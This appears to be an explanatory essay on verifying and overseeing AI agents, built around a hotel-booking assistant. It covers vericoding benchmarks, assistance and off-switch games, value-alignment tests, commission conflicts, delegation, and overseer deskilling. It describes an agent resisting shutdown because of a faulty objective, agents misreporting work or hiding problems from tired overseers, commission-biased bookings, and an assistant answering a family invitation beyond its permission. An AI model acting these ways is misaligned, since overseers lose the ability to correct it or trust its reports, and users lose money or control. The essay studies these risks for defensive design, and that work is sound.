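"Vericoding" means having a language model write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. The name contrasts it with "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and get code that may contain bugs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested general-purpose models on them.

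| Language | How it handles proofs | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An automatic prover does most of the work, with hints in the code | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | Similar to Dafny, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | The model writes the proof itself, with some automatic help | 7,141 | 27% |

The success rates aren't a fair ranking of the languages, since the problems differ in number and probably in difficulty. But the automatic prover may well account for much of Dafny's lead, because it leaves less of the proof for the model to write.

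These rates come from September 2025 and are probably out of date. The best models went from 68% to 96% in a year on the narrower task of verification alone in Dafny. Newer benchmarks are also closer to real work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which models complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing software project, where a proof may depend on many other files.

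For an overseer, a failed proof is much less dangerous than a false pass. A faulty program that passes ordinary tests looks like a correct one, but when a model fails at vericoding, the checker rejects its work, so the user knows the program isn't ready. A model that succeeds 27% of the time can therefore be useful if someone can afford to let it try again.

### From a request to a specification

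Most people can't write a specification in logic, and many programmers never have. Researchers therefore want models to translate ordinary requests into statements that a computer can check, a task they call intent formalisation. A 2024 paper by Shuvendu Lahiri, cited in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), evaluated how well models do this. Some benchmarks, such as *VerifyThisBench* (2025), require models to produce the program, the specification and the proof together.

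An agent that writes its own specification raises the same problem as one that writes its own tests. If the model misreads the request, it can write the wrong specification and then a program that provably meets it. A proof checker can't detect this error because it compares the program only with the specification, not with what the person wanted. Someone has to validate the specification, but they may not be able to read it.

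Examples can help users settle what a specification means without reading a formula. A traveller who asks for "at most €200 a night" could mean that no single night may cost more, or that the average may not. These rules look similar in logical notation, but the software can look for a case where they give different results and show it to the traveller, such as a hotel that costs €180, €180 and €230 for three nights. The average is about €197, so accepting the hotel suggests that the traveller meant the average, while rejecting it suggests a limit on each night.

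The same method can expose a specification that is too weak or too strict. If the software shows that the specification would accept an empty list as correctly sorted, almost anyone will object. If it shows a good result that the specification would reject, the user can relax the rule. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified were looking for specifications that were too strict, but they had to find them by hand.

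The software's questions can only cover differences between the versions it has generated. If none of those versions mentions city tax, it won't produce an example that does. Each question also takes some attention, so a long series could tire people as permission prompts do.

### Joining agents to analysis tools

Formal proof is the strictest of a family of analysis tools that also includes compilers, fuzzers and programs that search code for known kinds of mistake. There is a good argument for building these tools into the agent loop, because language models are good at producing code but give no guarantee about it, and the tools can provide independent evidence. An agent can run a tool after each change and use the result to choose its next step. Since people have less reason to trust an AI programmer than a colleague whose work they know, the AI should have to provide at least as much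 evidence as the colleague does.

The Bun rewrite supports this argument. At one point the compiler produced about 16,000 errors, far too many for one person to work through quickly, and the agents used them as a task list. Bun's fuzzer now sends the bugs it finds to an agent, which reproduces each one and proposes a fix for people to review. Reviewers can then examine a specific failure instead of a million lines of code.

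But a tool gives evidence only about the faults it checks for, and agents will work towards whatever it measures. The stubs, for example, passed the compiler. The tools therefore have to cover the qualities users care about, and nobody has tools for all of them.

### What a guarantee covers

Rust's compiler provides a limited kind of proof, so the Bun rewrite illustrates what such guarantees leave out. The compiler rules out certain memory errors in ordinary Rust code, but a programmer can mark a block "unsafe" to let it do things the compiler can't verify. The guarantee for the rest of the program then depends on those blocks being correct.

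Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI agents produced a week after the rewrite, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that developers could remove about 9,300. It also identified functions labelled safe that could still cause memory errors. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises an earlier bug report about one such function. Such mistakes are serious because other programmers and the compiler rely on the label. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was still inside unsafe blocks, and a reviewer who can't read everything could sensibly start with that code.

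Formal proofs also depend on assumptions. A proof that the sorting function is correct assumes that the proof checker, the compiler and the computer work properly. It doesn't cover anything the specification omits, such as how long the function takes. It also can't show that the prices are current. If a booking site supplies last week's prices, the program will sort them correctly, but the traveller may still choose the wrong hotel.

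For an agent, the largest gap in what tests and proofs cover is the model itself. Engineers might prove that the payment code never charges more than €800, and the harness can enforce that limit during every run, but the proof doesn't cover the model's decision to pay one hotel rather than another.

Much of what people ask agents to do has no complete specification. Nobody can list every feature of a good hotel or a well-worded letter, and two reasonable people might want different things. Parts of these tasks are still easy to check.

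| Task | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a hotel | Dates, total price, distance, cancellation terms | Whether a quieter street is worth a longer walk |
| Writing to a landlord | Names, dates, the amount of the deposit | Whether the letter is firm without starting a quarrel |
| Rewriting a program | Compilation, existing tests, proved properties | Whether colleagues will be able to maintain it |

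A designer can use this division to decide what to show the user. If software has confirmed the landlord's name and the size of the deposit, the tenant can read the letter for its tone. The screen should also show that no one has checked the tone yet, so that the passed checks don't make the whole letter look approved.

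## How can people tell whether an agent serves their interests and values?

People can compare an agent's choices with their own, but nobody can yet certify that an agent built on a language model will serve its user. The most rigorous test assumes that the agent weighs its options consistently, which a language model may not do. The agent may also earn money for the company that supplies it, and a single choice, such as a booking, rarely shows whether this influenced the agent.

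### Four standards for one booking

"Serving the user" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between agents that follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. For the hotel assistant, these reduce to what the traveller said, what they meant, what is good for them, and what is fair to other people, and a booking can meet one of these four standards but fail another.

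The traveller asked for a hotel for the Lisbon conference at under €200 a night. A €195 room an hour from the venue fits those words but not what the traveller meant. Gabriel gives the example of an agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles collecting points, and never finished the race.

Now suppose the traveller wants the cheapest room within walking distance, and the assistant books it. The room is non-refundable, and an unopened email says the conference may move to another week. The assistant has done what the traveller meant, but the booking is probably bad for them.

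The assistant could protect the traveller by reserving refundable rooms at five hotels and cancelling four of them on the last free day. This is good for the traveller, who pays nothing extra and can choose among all five hotels until then, but it is unfair to the four hotels that hold a room for someone who won't come, and to other travellers who find those hotels full. Gabriel makes the same point with theft, which may be in a person's interest even though they have no right to steal.

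A single refundable reservation near the venue meets all four standards. Other cases are harder because people disagree about what is fair. Most would probably object to five reservations, but fewer to two. Gabriel therefore thinks designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept, instead of trying to identify the one true moral theory.

Having the agent learn from the traveller's past bookings does not settle these questions, because the same behaviour can have several explanations. Someone who always books cheap rooms may be thrifty, or may have had an employer who refused to pay more. Past choices can also reflect what people have learned to put up with. A wheelchair user who has rarely found a suitable room may have stopped looking for one, and an agent that copies their old bookings will keep choosing unsuitable rooms.

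The second and third standards conflict when people want something that is bad for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an assistant should benefit users when they ask for help, and in the way they expect. On this view, the hotel assistant should tell the traveller about the unopened email, then book the cheap room if the traveller still wants it.

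### Who gains and who loses

Gabriel and colleagues then widen the question from the user alone to include the agent, the developer and society. They count an agent as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. The hotel examples in this table are invented.

| Who gains | Who loses | How it might happen with the hotel assistant |
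|---|---|---|
| Agent | User | Its goal is to complete bookings, so it talks the traveller out of a sensible cancellation |
| Agent | Society | It posts false reviews to make its suggestions more persuasive |
| User | Society | It holds five rooms for one traveller |
| Developer | User | It recommends the hotel that pays the highest commission |
| Developer | Society | The company releases it without proper testing, and hotels have to deal with its mistakes |
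| Society | User | It reports every traveller's movements to the government in the name of security |
| Nobody | User | A fault makes it book the wrong week |
| Nobody | Society | It ranks guesthouses lower if their owners have foreign names |

The list leaves out agents that favour the user at the developer's expense. For example, an agent that strongly protects privacy may stop a company from collecting valuable data. Gabriel and colleagues regard this as a possible commercial problem, but not necessarily an ethical one.

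Almost every booking favours someone, and the word "disproportionately" does not specify how much favour is too much. Gabriel and colleagues want societies to decide what is proportionate through fair public deliberation, and they expect the answer to vary somewhat between places and uses.

The table is more useful for deciding what to look for than for explaining a particular booking. If the assistant picks a hotel that costs €15 more than a similar one nearby, the reason could be a commission, a fault, or a sound judgement that the cheaper hotel is noisy. The traveller would see the same confirmation in all three cases.

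### Agents that are unsure what people want

Some researchers want to build agents that find out what the user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot can therefore do well only by learning about the person, and the person has a reason to teach it.

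In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If they ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that they strongly prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If they instead make one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they have no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

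The same uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the hotel assistant estimates that a booking has an 80% chance of being worth €100 to the traveller and a 20% chance of costing them €200. Booking at once is worth 0.8 × €100 − 0.2 × €200 = €40 on average, and doing nothing is worth €0. If the assistant proposes the booking and the traveller always judges it correctly, the good bookings go ahead and the bad ones don't, so the average rises to €80. The assistant should therefore let the traveller decide. In general, the benefit of deferring to the person is:

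(average value if the person decides) − (value of the better of acting at once and doing nothing)

The benefit of deferring is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The calculation resembles Horvitz's rule for when to ask, except that a designer adds Horvitz's rule, whereas this agent defers because doing so serves its objective.

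Asking is worth less when the traveller checks bookings carelessly. If the traveller stops only 13.6% of bad bookings, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers stopped dangerous commands, asking is worth €45.44, only slightly more than booking at once. If the traveller also refuses one good booking in ten by mistake, asking is worth €37.44, and the assistant does better by not asking.

Sometimes an agent shouldn't defer to its user. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But an agent that can decide when its user is too careless to be in charge is a poor basis for oversight, especially since many users approve prompts by reflex. The car's designers should decide who gets the off switch, and the car shouldn't be able to change their decision.

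### What assistance games assume

The argument also assumes that the true values are among the possibilities the agent considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they aren't. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on something that only the person knows. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action even if the person tells it to shut down, because that action is the best choice in every possibility it considers.

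The error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the person can gain in the rest of the game. A shutdown command that the agent must obey makes the average result positive again, at 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Carey's examples therefore support putting the stop control outside the model and preventing the agent from bypassing it. Uncertainty about what the user wants may make an agent more cooperative, but it can't replace that control.

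The agent also needs a good model of how people behave and must solve a very hard planning problem. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) made progress on both in a building game based on Minecraft. The person knows which house they want, and the assistant has to work this out by watching. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

With the assistant's help, a simulated partner placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200, and the completed share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. The assistant also significantly reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it inferred the right height and removed the rest.

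Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with the usual way of training AI assistants, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. This training can reward deception because raters can be fooled, and it discourages clarifying questions because each answer has to score well by itself. The researchers suggest that assistance games could replace it for language models. But their game has a simple goal, with one correct block for each position in the house, while a hotel booking has no hidden right answer of that kind.

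Some critics doubt that people's values have the form that these games require. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which set of preferences a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one at all. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A traveller may have no fixed way to weigh a quiet night against dinner with an old friend across town. They might work out what matters to them only when they have to choose, and people do change their criteria partway through a task.

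*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a more moderate position. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. Preferences are therefore useful evidence about what someone values, but satisfying them shouldn't be the final goal. This seems the better position for a designer, because the assistant can still learn a great deal from a traveller's choices even if no formula captures all of them.

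Finally, the basic game includes only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) considers a robot that serves several people with different preferences. If two colleagues share a flat in Lisbon, one may exaggerate how much they hate noise to get the flat they prefer. The paper examines whether people will exaggerate less if they have to give something up to do it. For example, if each colleague first had to spend a few nights in places of their own choosing, one who pretended to need silence would have to pass up noisier places they liked better.

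### A test with two questions

An agent that has already learned what to value needs a different kind of check. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this check to a driving test, which a person could give to any agent. The paper assumes that the agent scores each option by multiplying each of its features by a fixed weight and adding the results, and that it always picks the highest-scoring option. Each choice the agent makes between two options then rules out some of the possible weights.

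Suppose a hotel room has only two features, its price and whether it is refundable:

score = −*a* × price + *b* × refundable

Here "refundable" is 1 if the traveller can get the money back and 0 if not. The traveller would pay up to €20 extra for a refundable room, so for them *b* is 20 times *a*. They ask the agent two questions.

1. Would you choose a refundable room at €195 or a non-refundable one at €180? The traveller prefers the refundable room. An agent that agrees must have −195*a* + *b* > −180*a*, so *b* > 15*a*.
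2. Would you choose a refundable room at €210 or a non-refundable one at €180? The traveller prefers the non-refundable room. An agent that agrees must have −180*a* > −210*a* + *b*, so *b* < 30*a*.

An agent passes only if *b* is between 15*a* and 30*a*. This requires *a* to be positive, so the test also rules out any agent that prefers higher prices.

| Agent | *a* | *b* | First choice | Second choice | Result |
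|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights as the traveller | 1 | 20 | Refundable | Non-refundable | Pass |
| Cares too little about refunds | 1 | 5 | Non-refundable | Non-refundable | Fail |
| Cares too much about refunds | 1 | 50 | Refundable | Refundable | Fail |
| Prefers higher prices | −1 | 0 | Refundable | Refundable | Fail |

If refundable rooms always cost either at most €15 extra or at least €30 extra, an agent that passes will always choose as the traveller would. If some cost an amount in between, its choices may differ slightly. For example, an agent with *b* = 29*a* would pass but might pay €28 extra for a refund option that the traveller values at €20, a loss of €8. No agent that passes can cost the traveller more than €10 this way. Brown and colleagues allow for such small losses by letting the tester set a maximum acceptable loss.

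The same method works with more features. In one example, an agent crosses a small island and has to avoid the water. Two questions were enough to verify any agent that met the method's assumptions. One checked whether the agent preferred reaching its destination to wandering further, and the other checked whether it preferred walking on land to entering the water.

Most people can't state how much weight they give each of their preferences, so Brown and colleagues also had software build a test from a person's choices. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, one six-question test distinguished acceptable agents from unacceptable ones with perfect accuracy. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. The drop suggests real preferences are harder to capture, although a pilot can't show how much harder.

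### Why a language model can pass and still fail its user

The guarantee depends on the fixed weights, but a language model has no explicit weights for price or refundability. Its parameters produce text, and nothing ensures that its choices follow one consistent formula. It might choose the refundable room when that room is listed first and the cheaper one when the order changes. Two correct answers would then be weak evidence about a third choice.

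Even a consistent agent could pass the test while giving weight to something the test leaves out. Suppose it also considers the commission each hotel pays, but the commission is the same for every room in the test. The commission can't affect the agent's answers, so the agent passes. Brown and colleagues assume that the person and the agent use the same features, which they call their biggest assumption.

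A model's statements about a choice may also differ from its actions. Models often fail to ask about ambiguities they can recognise, and agents sometimes misreport their work. An assistant that says it would pay €15 more for a refundable room may therefore still book the cheaper one.

Watching what the agent does provides better evidence, but Brown and colleagues point out that it can't provide certainty either, because the agent may act differently the next time it faces the same situation. A tester could still learn a lot by having the agent make many bookings on a simulated website, changing one feature at a time and varying the order and wording. The results would be statistical evidence about similar bookings. They wouldn't prove that the agent shares the traveller's values, and they would be little help in predicting how it writes letters or manages a bank account.

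### Agents that earn money for someone else

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to get an employee with different interests to do what the employer wants. They argue that an AI agent is an easier case because it has no desires of its own. If people could describe exactly what they wanted, they could program it in.

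This overlooks the company that programs the assistant. Suppose two refundable hotels are equally good and equally close to the venue. One costs €180 and pays the company a 5% commission, or €9. The other costs €195 and pays 20%, or €39. If the assistant picks the second, the traveller loses €15 and the company gains €30. The assistant may already know exactly what the traveller wants, in which case asking more questions wouldn't help. The booking also passes every check on dates, price limit, distance and cancellation terms.

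Lawyers, trustees and others who act for a client often have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the client's interests first and forbids them from making a secret profit from their position. A similar duty for AI agents would have to apply to the company, since software can't be held responsible for breaking it. For the hotel assistant, it could mean that the company keeps commissions out of the ranking or passes them on to the traveller.

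Charging users a subscription instead of taking commissions would remove one conflict but not all of them. The company would still profit from keeping its subscribers, and Gabriel and colleagues warn that suppliers may encourage people to depend on one assistant so that they don't switch. For example, the hotel assistant might store the traveller's preferences in a form that no competitor can use.

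Gabriel and colleagues say that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal", because a perfectly loyal agent would hold all five hotel rooms. A duty of loyalty would settle conflicts between the traveller and the company, but other rules would have to protect everyone else.

A loyal agent can still serve its user badly if sellers learn to exploit it. If an assistant booking a hotel room tended to accept the first reasonable offer, hotels would compete to reply quickly instead of offering better rooms. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source simulation, developed at Microsoft, for studying such problems. In it, AI agents for customers and businesses search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and make payments. The data are artificial, so researchers can control what each customer needs and what each business offers, then measure how much customers benefit and how easily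 the agents are manipulated. Researchers could also use this kind of simulation to test for divided loyalty by adding commissions.

### What would reveal divided loyalty

To notice the €15 loss, the traveller would have to see the hotel that the assistant rejected and what the company would earn from each booking. A useful message might read: "Hotel Aurora costs €195, and we earn €39 if you book it. Another hotel meets all your requirements for €180, and we would earn €9." The traveller can then ask why the assistant chose the more expensive hotel.

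Having the harness rather than the model write the report is safer for other kinds of evidence, but it isn't enough here because the harness belongs to the company with the conflict of interest. The company could leave the cheaper hotel out of the search results, and neither the trace nor the message would reveal the omission. The traveller could check another website, but if they have to do this every time, the agent saves them little work.

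Small biases are also hard to detect from a few bookings. Suppose the assistant's choices cost €8 more on average than the best alternative for that traveller. Because hotels differ in ways that are hard to compare, the difference for a single booking typically varies from that average by about €30 in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual level of statistical confidence would then require about 110 bookings. Someone who travels five times a year would need 22 years to make that many, but an auditor could check for the bias in an afternoon using the company's records.

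An auditor could also give the assistant the same requests twice, swapping the commissions between the hotels the second time and leaving everything else unchanged. The commissions make no difference to the traveller, so a loyal assistant should choose the same hotels apart from random variation. If its choices shift towards the hotels that now pay higher commissions, the auditor has good evidence of divided loyalty. The auditor doesn't need to know what each traveller values, so the result is easier to interpret than that of a general test of values. The auditor does need enough access to change the commissions, and the company must not be able to tell test requests from real ones.

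### Decisions that people may want to keep

Suppose the assistant finds that the conference is on the same weekend as the traveller's sister's wedding. It correctly predicts from years of email that the traveller would choose the conference, so it declines the wedding invitation, sends a thoughtful apology and books the hotel. The sister may still reasonably feel that her sibling owed it to her to make the decision personally.

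The strongest argument against delegating some decisions, even to a reliable agent, is that their value depends partly on who makes them. This is true of an apology, a vote or a promise, and a more accurate agent wouldn't solve the problem. Gabriel and colleagues worry more broadly about autonomy. People who come to depend on assistants that choose well for them may no longer be sure that they control their own lives.

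Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, treats the legitimacy of delegation as a separate question from reliability. Mateescu considers delegation legitimate if it meets five conditions: (1) the user has authorised it and can withdraw that permission; (2) the agent's authority has clear limits; (3) the user can understand what the agent did and why; (4) the user can challenge, change or stop what the agent does; and (5) the user keeps the practical abilities needed to supervise and judge the work.

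The assistant's reply to the sister fails the first condition. The traveller gave it access to their email to find conference dates, and that access didn't include permission to answer family invitations. Mateescu warns that an agent's authority can come from default settings or very broad consent without the user having any meaningful control. A company could easily include "manage my calendar and invitations" in the permissions everyone accepts on the first day.

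The main reply is that delegation is ordinary and often necessary. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that driverless taxis would be useless if passengers had to specify every action. Passengers choose the destination and leave the rest to the car, although this gives up some control. Mateescu agrees that delegation is not inherently illegitimate. People have long used travel agents and accountants without losing control of their lives, and someone who is ill or short of time may gain more control by handing over routine work.

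The reply works well for choosing a route or comparing hotels, but less well for the wedding, because part of what matters to the sister is that the traveller makes the choice. No single list of decisions to leave to the user would suit everyone. One person may be happy to let an agent choose every restaurant on a trip, while another enjoys choosing them. Users therefore need to be able to say which decisions they want to keep, and agents should leave personal commitments to them unless told otherwise. Here, the assistant only had to ask, "The conference is on the same weekend as your sister's wedding. Which will you go to?" It could then have booked whatever travel was needed.

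## Can people keep overseeing agents well over time?

Overseeing agents may make people worse at overseeing them. Someone who mostly watches gets less practice at the work, knows less about its current state and gets used to approving what the agent does. Medical studies support parts of this account but disagree about whether skill fades. The most alarming claim, that careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee, is still a conjecture.

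### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The most important is taking over when something goes wrong, which demands more skill than usual, but automation has removed the practice that builds that skill.

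An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings. Bainbridge warns that an operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may become a beginner again. When they take over, they can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy adjustment.

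Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of the time were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would never do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly warns that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing when someone has left out a clause on purpose.

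Even a skilled person needs what researchers call situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts and understanding what they mean. Bainbridge observed that operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who makes the decisions builds this awareness along the way, but a person who steps in has to reconstruct it. If the hotel assistant suddenly displays "Accept €230?", a traveller who delegated the search won't know that the two cheaper hotels were full, which they would have learned by searching themselves.

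People can't realistically watch an agent continuously. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

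### Why people stop checking

Even diligent people can develop automation bias. Checking takes effort every time but helps only when the system is wrong. If an assistant gets 99 bookings in 100 right, a traveller who checks them all will usually find no mistake, and will come to see checking as a waste of time. A suggestion also affects what people look for, because they see it before forming their own view.

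*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several medical experiments on this question. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

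These figures probably exaggerate the effect in hospitals, where AI systems make far fewer errors and a mistake has real consequences. But they suggest that experience offers some protection against automation bias, so losing experience would make the bias worse.

A missing warning can also mislead people. In a small eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI system missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. An agent's overseer could make the same mistake with steps a monitor hasn't flagged.

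People also defer to human advice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Telling overseers that an agent is only software may therefore not help much.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. (Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the case against fully autonomous agents.) They argue that a user has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, checking accuracy and foreseeing harm. The agent produces more material than the user can follow, so the user falls back on quick, habitual judgements. With less practice, the user's critical thinking and knowledge of the task fade. Developers may then use these approvals to train the next version of the agent.

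There is good evidence that the volume of material is a problem. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test in which a system of five agents had to find the two cities farthest apart, from west to east, among the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this question, and the record ran to 7,230 words.

The evidence that attention declines is also fairly good, and includes the fall in catch rates over a session in Anthropic's experiment. But tiredness differs from loss of skill, because a tired reviewer may recover by the next morning, whereas someone who can no longer do the work needs retraining.

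### Does skill fade?

Some of the best evidence comes from two studies of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Both involved software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues published the Polish study in 2025, and it is one of the studies Sánchez reviews. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian study.

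| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Compared past records from the three months before and after the AI tool arrived | Followed doctors before, during and after use of the AI tool |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
| Success measure | Found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | Found at least one growth of 5 mm or more |
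| Rate without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% less experienced |
| Rate without AI, after | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% less experienced |

The Polish rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. In Norway, neither group's rate changed significantly after the tool was gone, but the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so they may have lost a moderate amount of skill.

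Timing may explain the difference, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other examinations while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used such a tool, a habit that could wear off. But they also cite a three-year study that found no decline in unassisted detection after the tool was introduced, though doctors may have been improving with experience during that time.

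The Polish situation is closer to that of most people who oversee agents, because they keep using the agents. However, the doctors still moved the camera and examined the bowel themselves during colonoscopies, while a person who delegates a whole task to an agent may practise none of it. Skill could therefore fade faster with agents, but these studies can't show whether it does.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that beginners will never develop the skills they need. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' success rate rose to 39.5% while they used the tool, but they showed no clear lasting gain. This suggests that people don't necessarily learn a task by getting help with it. The evidence is weak, since three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

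Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Connectivity is a measure of brain activity, so this evidence doesn't show that those people later become worse at judging an agent's work.

### Could careless approvals train worse agents?

Finally, training can reward an agent for hiding problems from a tired overseer. Suppose the hotel assistant has picked a bad hotel. Its report can disclose the problems ("non-refundable, 12 km from the venue") or hide them ("Great room, within budget!"). A tired traveller might approve 40 of 100 such bookings when the report discloses the problems and 95 when it hides them. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour hiding them. An alert traveller who opened the booking terms each time might approve 10 in either case, so the agent would gain nothing by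 hiding the problems.

This result can occur without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that the work is sound. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which steps its overseer rarely inspects and put its failures there.

There is evidence for parts of this process. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted overly agreeable models. In another study, users gave favourable ratings to real conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. But this evidence comes mostly from conversations, and Mitchell and colleagues call the full loop "potential" and don't demonstrate it in an agent.

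Developers also train models on automatic tests and on ratings from other models, which makes users' approvals less influential. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further problem because human feedback then does less to correct the model. Their concern is reasonable, but when approvals have less influence, tired users are also less able to make agents worse.

One of their proposals could test the idea. Developers could track whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its user shows more signs of fatigue. This pattern wouldn't prove that training caused it, but its absence over several versions of an agent would count against the idea.

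### Is effective oversight infeasible?

Passi, in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, argued in September 2025 that people currently can't oversee agents effectively, because what an agent plans and then does can drift from what the user asked for, its work is hard to observe, and judging its decisions depends on the context. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) makes the narrower claim that supervising and controlling a system in real time is often infeasible.

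Passi and Singh observed all three difficulties in a computational biology laboratory. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

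The scientists did catch the error, though, by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. The same researcher also had a quick check for another task, tracking the flies' legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so lines showing their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But the graph would still look plausible if the labels were off by a single video frame.

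Calling oversight "infeasible" in general therefore seems too strong, since experts with time and a good way to check an agent's work can oversee some of it. The claim is much more convincing for an ordinary user who has to follow everything an agent does while doing something else.

In a July 2026 report published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that companies still make that user responsible. When OpenAI launched an agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because they could approve important actions or interrupt the agent. But a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh say builders favour such controls partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

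They warn that users then become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Yet Solutions Review reports that in a survey of a thousand American workers who use AI, 70% said that AI's reliability came from human review, and only 17% said it was reliable on its own.

Users still bear some responsibility, such as when they turn off approval prompts or grant very broad permissions. But if responsibility requires power and knowledge, as Sterz and colleagues argue, companies that withhold either can't put all the blame on the user. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want organisations that deploy agents to decide in advance who can stop a run, and to give that person the time and expertise to do it well.

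Passi wrote the September 2025 paper and co-wrote the Data & Society report, the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, and the interview study of 17 developers, so the agreement between these four works is not independent confirmation.

### Fewer, weightier decisions

Others think human oversight can work if people do less of it. Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents* summarises a proposal to match review to risk. Software would monitor routine actions, certain conditions would trigger human review, and some actions would always need a person's authorisation. Futurium's *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission forum, proposes separating actions that people can delegate from those they can't.

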